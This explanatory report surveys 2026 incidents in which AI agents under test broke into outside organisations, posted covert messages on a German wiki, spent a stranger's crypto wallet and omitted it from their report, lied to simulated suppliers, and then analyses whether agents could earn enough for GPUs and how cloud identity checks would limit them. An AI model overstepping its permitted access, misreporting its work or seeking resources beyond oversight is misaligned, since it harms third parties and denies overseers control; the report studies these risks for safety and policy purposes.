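OpenAI reported a smaller problem in the same month. It had trained another model to work alone for very long periods, and the model also persisted when it reached the limits of its sandbox, according to a disclosure quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then let staff use it again under monitoring.

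### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cases, which the company found by reviewing records of old tests. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

The same outside company had built all the tests. Each one gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Seven runs led to break-ins, and each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

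| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Was unable to abort its task, then broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
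| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 systems installed it, then entered a security company's database |

Claude Mythos 5 came closest to acquiring money. It needed an email address to publish its package, and it needed a phone number, which cost money, to register the address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, according to Anthropic, but the model found a way to do without the phone number. Payment and identity checks blocked the model at one service but didn't stop the attack, because the model could go elsewhere.

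Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Only about 2% of those records showed signs of possible internet access, so the small number of incidents is weak evidence of how Claude would behave if it were online more often.

### Incidents at test organisations, Meta and Google

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that, in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. The Next Web reports that AISI ran its test 122 times and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if each happened in a different run, 84% of the runs had none.

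Some of the 19 were serious. An agent sent files to real software developers, a few of them containing malware, and tried to persuade the developers to run them. AISI had never seen a model target real people this way. One agent also left a leaked password and instructions for others taking the same test, and later agents used them, including one running on an OpenAI model.

In its account of tests by outside organisations, OpenAI reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about another incident, in tests in which models were asked to find hidden information.

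Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

### The German wiki

Some of the agents' activity on outside websites did not involve hacking. In May, OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEWiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share links and leave one another messages. A timeline by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, starts with test posts on another wiki on 11 May. On 2 June, a DSEWiki moderator noticed the posts there and began deleting them, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

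Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. They counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode and promised to publish rules for disclosing such behaviour. The company had known about the episode for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

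Other researchers soon found more sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers behind the wiki report, told Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters that her group had counted 23 and that all such estimates were incomplete. On one group of text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa, according to Fortune (2026). Agents also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which left their queries in a public log.

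A version of Reuters' report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) called this closer to spam than to hacking. The agents gained places to store text and a way to communicate, but no useful amount of computing power. Being able to communicate can still help them obtain other things. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others within hours.

### Break-ins during ordinary data tasks

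Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked websites while looking for ordinary data. Its September report names the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics body of New South Wales, the University of New Mexico's digital library, and Data USA, a free service that collects US government data. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), the agents turned to hacking when they could not find the information on the organisations' public pages. Transluce linked the attacks on the Australian institute and Data USA to the group of agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

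On the day Transluce published its report, the Australian government announced a more serious case. In June, OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. They saw non-public information and gained write access to the agency's file servers. OpenAI told the government on 10 September.

Transluce found strong evidence of such activity from as early as March, two months before the earliest warning signs OpenAI has described, and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found traces until at least 16 September, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. The latest activity seemed to include failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, this would be one of the clearest attempts by a company's agents to obtain money, but Transluce could see only the traces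 left on outside systems, not the task the agents had been given.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents of this type, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" and discovered them months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some cases, its models had been asked only to look up public data, according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

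### The cryptocurrency wallet

In the best-documented case of an agent taking money, the money was worth almost nothing. On 26 June, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers use Sepolia to try out programs without risking real funds. They pay fees in test tokens, which some services give away.

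OpenAI had not given the model a wallet containing tokens or permission to spend any. The model tried to get free tokens and failed. It then checked 362 wallet addresses until it found one with enough to cover the fees, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*.

The logs show that the model considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided that it could, because its credentials were already public and the tokens had no cash value. Schenck (2026), in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*, calls using the wallet minor theft. The model paid the fees, finished the task and wrote a report that did not mention the spending. OpenAI found out about the spending on 25 September, 13 weeks later, when it audited earlier runs.

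The financial loss was trivial, and OpenAI was more concerned about the model's reasoning. According to its incident report, which Grigera Naón quotes, the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it should have had the owner's consent. The decision looked easy here because the tokens were worthless, but a model that makes such decisions for itself might also conclude that a large company would not miss a few dollars, or that an idle server was free to use.

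The model may have left the fees out of its report to hide the spending, or because it treated them as a detail of no interest to whoever had set the task. Either way, anyone who relied on the report would have thought the task had gone as planned. OpenAI says it now stops models from connecting to the internet during similar tests and monitors all model activity.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

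| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 test | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| German wiki | May and June | A moderator, on 2 June | 4 September |
| Agency holding Medicare data | June | OpenAI, which told Australia on 10 September | 23 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, on 25 September | October |
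| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July |

The people whose systems the agents used sometimes noticed within days, while the companies running the agents could take months. The agents did not need much skill at hiding. They left 70,000 messages on OpenAI's own server and thousands of posts on a public website. Earlier in the year, METR had found that agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, but in these cases nobody investigated for a long time.

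In September, OpenAI set up a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October, its public list had 19 incidents. Some of that growth reflects a more thorough search, so a longer list does not necessarily mean the agents are getting worse.

### Whether any agent ran itself on the machines it took

No agent in these incidents is known to have run its own model on a machine it had taken over. The agents did run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and store files in other people's accounts. In May they had also set up a small web application on Hugging Face's hosting service, under somebody else's account, to relay their internet traffic. Inside OpenAI's network, staff shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The models themselves ran on OpenAI's GPUs throughout,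 at OpenAI's expense.

The way the attack on Hugging Face ended supports this. The attack faded when most of the runs stopped on 12 July, although the stolen access still worked for another day. An agent with a working copy of itself on one of Hugging Face's machines could have continued the attack.

The agents probably had the skill to set up a copy of a model. Claude Opus 4.6 installed an open-weight model on a second machine in 81% of Palisade's trials, and Hugging Face has many open-weight models to download. An OpenAI agent would have found it much harder to install its own model, which is closed. But either kind of copy would have done little to help an agent pass ExploitGym, because the agent already had a strong model and free computing power.

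METR's term "rogue deployment" does not quite fit, because OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, though it had not approved what they did. OpenAI also paid for far more computing power than the thieves in Sysdig's November case obtained. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

Stolen access outlasted the agents that had obtained it, however, and later agents could continue the work of earlier ones without anyone copying a model. Agents whose budgets were running out passed their notes to others with more left. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used it to regain administrator access there. To get rid of the agents, OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster as well as stop them.

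### Taking resources for a task and seeking independence

An agent that steals resources to complete a task needs them only until the task is done, while an agent seeking independence would want resources that let it keep running after its operator tried to stop it. The theft can look the same in both cases. The difference shows in what the agent does next, for example whether it takes more than the task requires, saves some for later, or resists being shut down.

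By this standard, the model in the wallet case was clearly trying to complete its task, since it took enough to pay the fees and then finished its work. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to get an email address for its attack. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is harder to explain this way because it served no task.

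The agents at Hugging Face behaved in ways that make little sense if they were trying to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. METR describes one that accepted what another agent called "permadeath". When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials on 13 July, some agents waited or told the others that the access no longer worked. They often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

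Some of METR's findings point the other way. It had AI agents analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials in 66 cases and opportunistic exploration in 44. METR did not check these labels in detail, but they suggest that many agents were gathering things that might be useful later, as well as what they needed at the time. Some also aimed to make the whole group more capable. One of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September involved removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to the headline of Forlini's (2026) article *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. That sounds like a move towards independence from instructions, though an agent that ignores instructions still needs a computer to run on.

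The distinction is also less reassuring than it seems, because an agent's task can make independence useful. The agents at Hugging Face had limited budgets and were working on a test that would end. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, could always benefit from more computing power, and being shut down would stop it from pursuing that goal. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances.

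### How well the companies' explanations hold up

The companies gave three main explanations: faulty test set-ups, disabled safeguards, and models that pursued their tasks recklessly.

A faulty set-up gave Claude internet access in Anthropic's four incidents, but it doesn't explain why Claude attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

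The other incidents fit the first explanation even less well. AISI had connected its test to the internet on purpose, and OpenAI's agents had to get past controls meant to keep them offline.

There is better evidence that safeguards would have helped. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced limits that its public products have. OpenAI says the protections in those products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic's tests found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore less likely to break into outside systems. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the systems were simulated.

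Recklessness explains the most cases, including the wallet and the data tasks, which were not security tests. It also fits what Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026), which was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Training probably contributed, since OpenAI had rewarded persistence in its research model and then gave many copies of it impossible tasks.

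Outside researchers accept much of this but add details missing from the companies' first accounts. Chan stresses in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company* that AI carried out the attack itself, unlike the cases in which people hack with its help. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the test's answers, but METR found that most were more interested in how the scoring worked. METR also found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway. Only a few considered alerting a person, and none did. Some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, which single-minded pursuit of a task doesn't explain. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, but METR did not investigate the cause.

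METR's account also has weaknesses. Its team had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation to test whether its newer models were less reckless. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the scenario was simulated, which was true this time.

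## AI agents that earn and spend money

OpenAI paid for the computing power behind its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An agent without an operator would have to pay for its own, and to do so lawfully it would have to earn more from customers than it spent on goods, advertising and compute. Most of the public evidence on whether agents can do this comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated and real businesses.

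### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, which the researchers nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler, but the agent wasn't told that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

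The shop lost money, mainly because Claudius judged prices and customers poorly. When one employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also bought metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Anthropic reports that after one employee questioned the point of an employee discount when nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

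None of the other agents that Andon Labs was running had made a meaningful profit by August 2025 either, even though staff regularly stepped in to help, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

The shop improved in its second phase, which Anthropic described that December in a follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. An AI "chief executive", which Anthropic had added to supervise Claudius, reported revenue of $408.75 on one good day and $2,649.20 so far towards a quarterly target of $15,000. (It then got the remaining gap wrong by about $64.)

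Some of the improvement came because customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. But at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic installed another machine, reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and approved every purchase, and they sometimes had to stop the agents from breaking the law. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance, a type of contract that the United States has banned since 1958. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An agent on its own would have nobody to warn it, and mistakes like these could cost it far more than pricing an item badly.

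### A simulated year with a vending machine

A simulation removes the human helpers and lets researchers repeat a task many times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine, partly to test whether they could acquire capital. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered.

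The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

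Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score so far, $16,484. GPT-6 Astra is second with $15,515, according to a Chinese news report from November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000, so the best model earns roughly a quarter of that. In September the record was rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would reach the human estimate in 2031.

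Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, with $9,628, and seems to have known it was being tested. It recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the set-up. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained poorly, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score, 新智元 reports.

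The models also earned some of the profits dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models in its title lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also kept goods it had not paid for, and the other two refused to give customers refunds. A real supplier could stop deliveries or sue. Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them and never lied.

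When the three models ran competing machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average profit fell to $10,530, about 27% less than it earned alone. A real business usually has competitors, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

### Real businesses with their own funds

Andon Labs has also given agents control of real shops. In April 2026, an agent called Luna took over a San Francisco store with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders for things the store did not need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and a store losing money fast, according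 to the headline Slashdot carried.

The agents in these shops make the business decisions, but people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). An agent trying to support itself could more easily sell things that it can produce on a computer and deliver over the internet.

At the end of November, Andon Labs ran *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which it asked three models to think of business ideas and make as much real profit as they could. Each model ran five businesses and had $1,000 for each. The agents received a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and avoid unsolicited sales messages.

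After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |
| Total | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $183 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent just $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept the terms of service of websites the businesses needed, and turned away customers who were willing to pay. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three and the least careful. It promised customers things it did not yet have and twice gave false personal details on sign-up forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

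Claude's results were the most promising. Its best sellers were funeral programmes and reports that builders need for energy permits. All its sales came through advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Claude took in $698 and lost $1,013, so it spent about $1,711. If 4% of the same visitors had bought something, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and it would have almost broken even. This estimate assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, and it leaves out the cost of running the model. A moderate improvement in selling could therefore turn the loss into a small profit, which fits Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business.

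The trial was too short to show whether any of the businesses would have become profitable. Few human businesses make money in their first three days either, and agents with more time could have dropped the weak ideas and kept the better ones. But at the average rate of loss, $1,000 would run out in about two and a half weeks.

The models also ranked very differently in the two tests. Claude Fable 5.2 was timid in the simulation but advertised heavily in the real trial and made nearly all the sales. GPT-6 Astra was among the best in the simulation, but its successor sold nothing in the real trial. Simulated scores may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would earn from real customers.

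### Whether earnings would cover a server

An agent that runs its own copy of a model has to earn enough to rent GPUs. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the four eight-GPU servers on which it ran Kimi K3, or $16 an hour for each server. Over a 30-day month, one server costs

$16 × 24 hours × 30 days = $11,520

This is a fairly low price. Amazon charges about twice as much for the older machine that thieves started in the November 2025 intrusion.

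The table compares the rent with profits in Vending-Bench 2. The monthly profit is the final balance minus the initial $500, divided by 12.

| Who runs the simulated machine | Profit per month | Server time it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $651 | 41 hours |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $1,332 | 83 hours |
| A person with a strong strategy (estimate) | $5,208 | 326 hours |
| Profit needed for a full month | $11,520 | 720 hours |

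The best score would pay for about three and a half days of server time a month. GLM-5.2 is more relevant because, unlike Gemini 4 Carbon, it is an open-weight model. Its profit would cover less than two days.

Agents in real trials also earned too little to rent a server. Renting one for the 77 hours of Andon Labs' trial would have cost $1,232, more than the combined revenue of all 15 businesses. On one good day, the shop in Anthropic's office took in slightly more than the $384 that a server costs per day, but it still had to pay for the goods it had sold.

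The comparison may understate the agent's ability, because running a single vending machine would leave the server almost idle. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, or two to three a second. An eight-GPU server can write far more than that by handling many conversations at once, so the agent could run several businesses for the same rent. Nine vending machines as profitable as Gemini 4 Carbon's would cover the rent, or 18 as profitable as GLM-5.2's. Even a skilled person would need three, so the low earnings partly reflect the small size of the business.

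Expanding would add costs, however, because each real machine would need a good site, money for stock and a person to fill it. The simulation also leaves out taxes, and its customers can't talk an agent into giving away everything it has, as the reporters did.

A smaller model would need less hardware. A single data-centre GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month, which is close to what the best models earn in the simulation. But those models don't fit on one GPU, and smaller models that do would probably earn less.

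An agent could also sell its work directly to clients. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Clients might still buy weaker work at a lower price, so this does not rule out freelance income. Crime might earn an agent more than any of these businesses. METR considered criminal revenue in its 2024 forecast, but the trials did not measure it.

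An agent that uses a hosted model through an account needs much less money. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol's simulated profit was more than 130 times its fees. To keep running on GPT-6 Sol, the agent would have to make about $9 a month after its other expenses, plus the cost of a small server. None of the 15 real businesses managed that in their first 77 hours, but it is a much easier target than $11,520. An agent that reached it would still depend on the model's provider.

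### Spending a user's money

An agent does not have to earn money if someone lets it spend theirs. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents for consumers, can make purchases through accounts that their users connect. Meta's competing agent, Muse, can do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute found that finance tools for agents were moving from reading data, such as account balances, to carrying out transactions, such as payments.

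An agent that can use a person's card still owns no money. The user or the bank can cap its spending, check the statement, dispute a charge and cancel the card. Anything the agent earns goes into an account that belongs to someone else, so it can't build up savings. An agent trying to keep running against its operator's wishes would need money most after the operator had tried to stop it, and a sensible user would cancel the card at that point.

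This was also true of the agents in Andon Labs' trials. The company supplied their bank accounts and debit cards and could take them away. The trials therefore tested whether an agent could run a business, not whether it could open an account or keep control of the profits.

Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because anyone with the key to a wallet can spend its contents without asking a bank. OpenAI's research model did this when it paid fees from a stranger's wallet. An agent that kept its own key could hold money that its operator could not freeze, although it would still need a seller willing to accept cryptocurrency.

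Spending limits protect well against some uses of compute and poorly against others. An agent limited to $200 a month could rent an eight-GPU server for only 12.5 hours, but the same $200 would cover GPT-6 Sol's fees for almost two simulated years of business. To prevent an agent from quietly paying for a second copy of itself, a user would have to check what it buys as well as how much it spends.

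Agents that can make payments also create a risk of fraud by people who misuse or deceive them. In its first report on the shop, Anthropic warned that criminals could use an AI's business skills to finance their activities, and that more capable AI systems might have reasons of their own to acquire resources without human oversight.

In the shop itself, Anthropic controlled spending by giving Claudius no way to pay for its orders, so a person had to approve each one. Supervision by another AI was much weaker. Claudius needed approval for financial decisions from the chief executive agent, which used the same underlying model. That agent refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief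 executive.

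## Identity checks and limits on cloud customers

An agent that had earned enough to rent GPUs would still need a provider to accept it as a customer. Large cloud companies let almost anyone open an account, but they don't let a new customer rent hundreds of GPUs on the first day.

### From a new account to a large one

Cloud companies ask for little when a customer opens an account. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the industry how cloud companies identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the replies. Companies had no standard set of questions, but they normally required an email address and a means of payment. The payment method serves as a partial identity check, because a bank has usually verified a person's identity before issuing a card.

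Even modest requirements like these can hold up an agent. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could not pay for a phone number. The published RepliBench scores don't show how models did on its simulated identity checks.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also limit customers with quotas. They publish their standard quotas and explain how to request more. A new account's quota for the most powerful GPU machines is often zero, so the customer has to request an increase and may have to explain what the machines are for. The companies disclose much less about how they judge these requests, so outsiders can't tell how often reviews block customers who should be blocked.

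Quotas also limit the damage when an intruder gets into an account. Brucato calculated the worst-case cost of LLMjacking by multiplying the victim's quota by the price.

Approval lets a customer rent a machine but does not guarantee that one is available, as the thieves in Sysdig's November case found. Shortages hurt new customers most, because established ones can book GPUs months ahead and commit to paying for them. Nobody designed this barrier to keep agents out, and it would disappear if supply caught up with demand, although quotas would remain.

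Providers can also suspend customers who break their terms of use. The large companies publish these terms but say little about what triggers a suspension, because criminals could use that information to avoid detection. A provider could notice an agent attacking other machines, but an agent that paid its bills and ran a language model would be harder to detect because thousands of other customers do the same.

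An agent that uses a hosted model needs only a small server and may face little beyond the payment check. One that needs four linked servers with eight GPUs each will probably face all of these limits.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. It was concerned about foreign hackers, not runaway AI agents. Hackers rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. Some rent from foreign resellers, which buy computing power from US companies and may not keep track of their own customers.

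Each US provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have had to:

- collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account
- work out whether the customer and its owners were American
- verify foreign customers well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were
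- decide when to refuse, restrict or close an account whose holder it could not verify
- keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

The proposal covered free trials and small virtual servers as well as GPU clusters. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and US providers would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days if it did not fix its failings.

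The proposal was lenient in other ways. It exempted American customers once the provider had established that they were American. Providers could choose how to verify identity and did not have to look at documents. Commerce also decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. US banks, by comparison, must collect an identification number from their customers.

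A separate part would have required providers to report to Commerce within 15 days when they knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to set the technical threshold later. The requirement covered only training, so an agent could have rented GPUs to run any number of copies of a finished model without triggering a report.

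### Objections and replies

Some commenters in 2021 predicted that any such rule would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the department's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective.

Other commenters wanted providers to verify all new customers. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already use similar checks to spot fraud, theft and terrorist financing. Commerce also wanted the records for investigations after an attack, and checks can help with that even if they stop few attackers from signing up.

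Companies worried about the cost. Commerce estimated it at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. Commerce based the low figure on about 25 providers that sell directly to customers and no US resellers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing, and averages about $93,000 per company. Commerce expected an average identity check, including record-keeping, to take an employee 20 minutes.

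An expense of that size matters little to the four companies that dominate the market but could be a serious burden for a small hosting firm. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body, are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Commerce considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea because attackers could then use those companies. It offered instead to let resellers adopt a larger provider's programme.

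The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict or ban customers from particular countries. Some commenters expected foreign customers to respond by moving to cloud companies outside the United States. An agent, which would have no loyalty to any supplier, could do the same.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices would be more effective than identity checks. It preferred programmes that watch for abuse, and the proposal already let providers with a strong enough programme apply for an exemption from the identity rules. The Chamber's argument has some merit for runaway agents, because an agent's behaviour may reveal it even when the name on the account is genuine. But monitoring is unlikely to detect an agent that behaves like a normal customer, so it would be better to have both monitoring and identity checks.

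### What became of the proposal

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The chip rules that Commerce issued in 2026 amend different regulations.

The Chamber had also asked Commerce to separate the AI reports from the identity checks, and the revocation of a presidential order has more or less done so. The reports rested on a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a White House notice (2025). The requirement that resellers abroad check their customers came from the same order. The identity checks for direct customers rest on a January 2021 order, which the notice still cites. That order depends on a declared national emergency over cyberattacks, which now runs until 1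 April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore still finish the part of the rule that covers direct customers.

Newer US rules on cloud customers are mainly about China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, made it easier to get permission to export certain AI chips there. One condition is that the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

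Until November, US export controls did not stop a data centre abroad from renting chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Commerce Department then addressed it with a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

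The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

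12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

That is enough for 23 installations of Kimi K3 like Hyperstack's, and it would cost about $1.1 million a month at Hyperstack's price. An agent renting a few servers would be far below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the rule would apply only if the agent used an account belonging to a company from one of the listed places.

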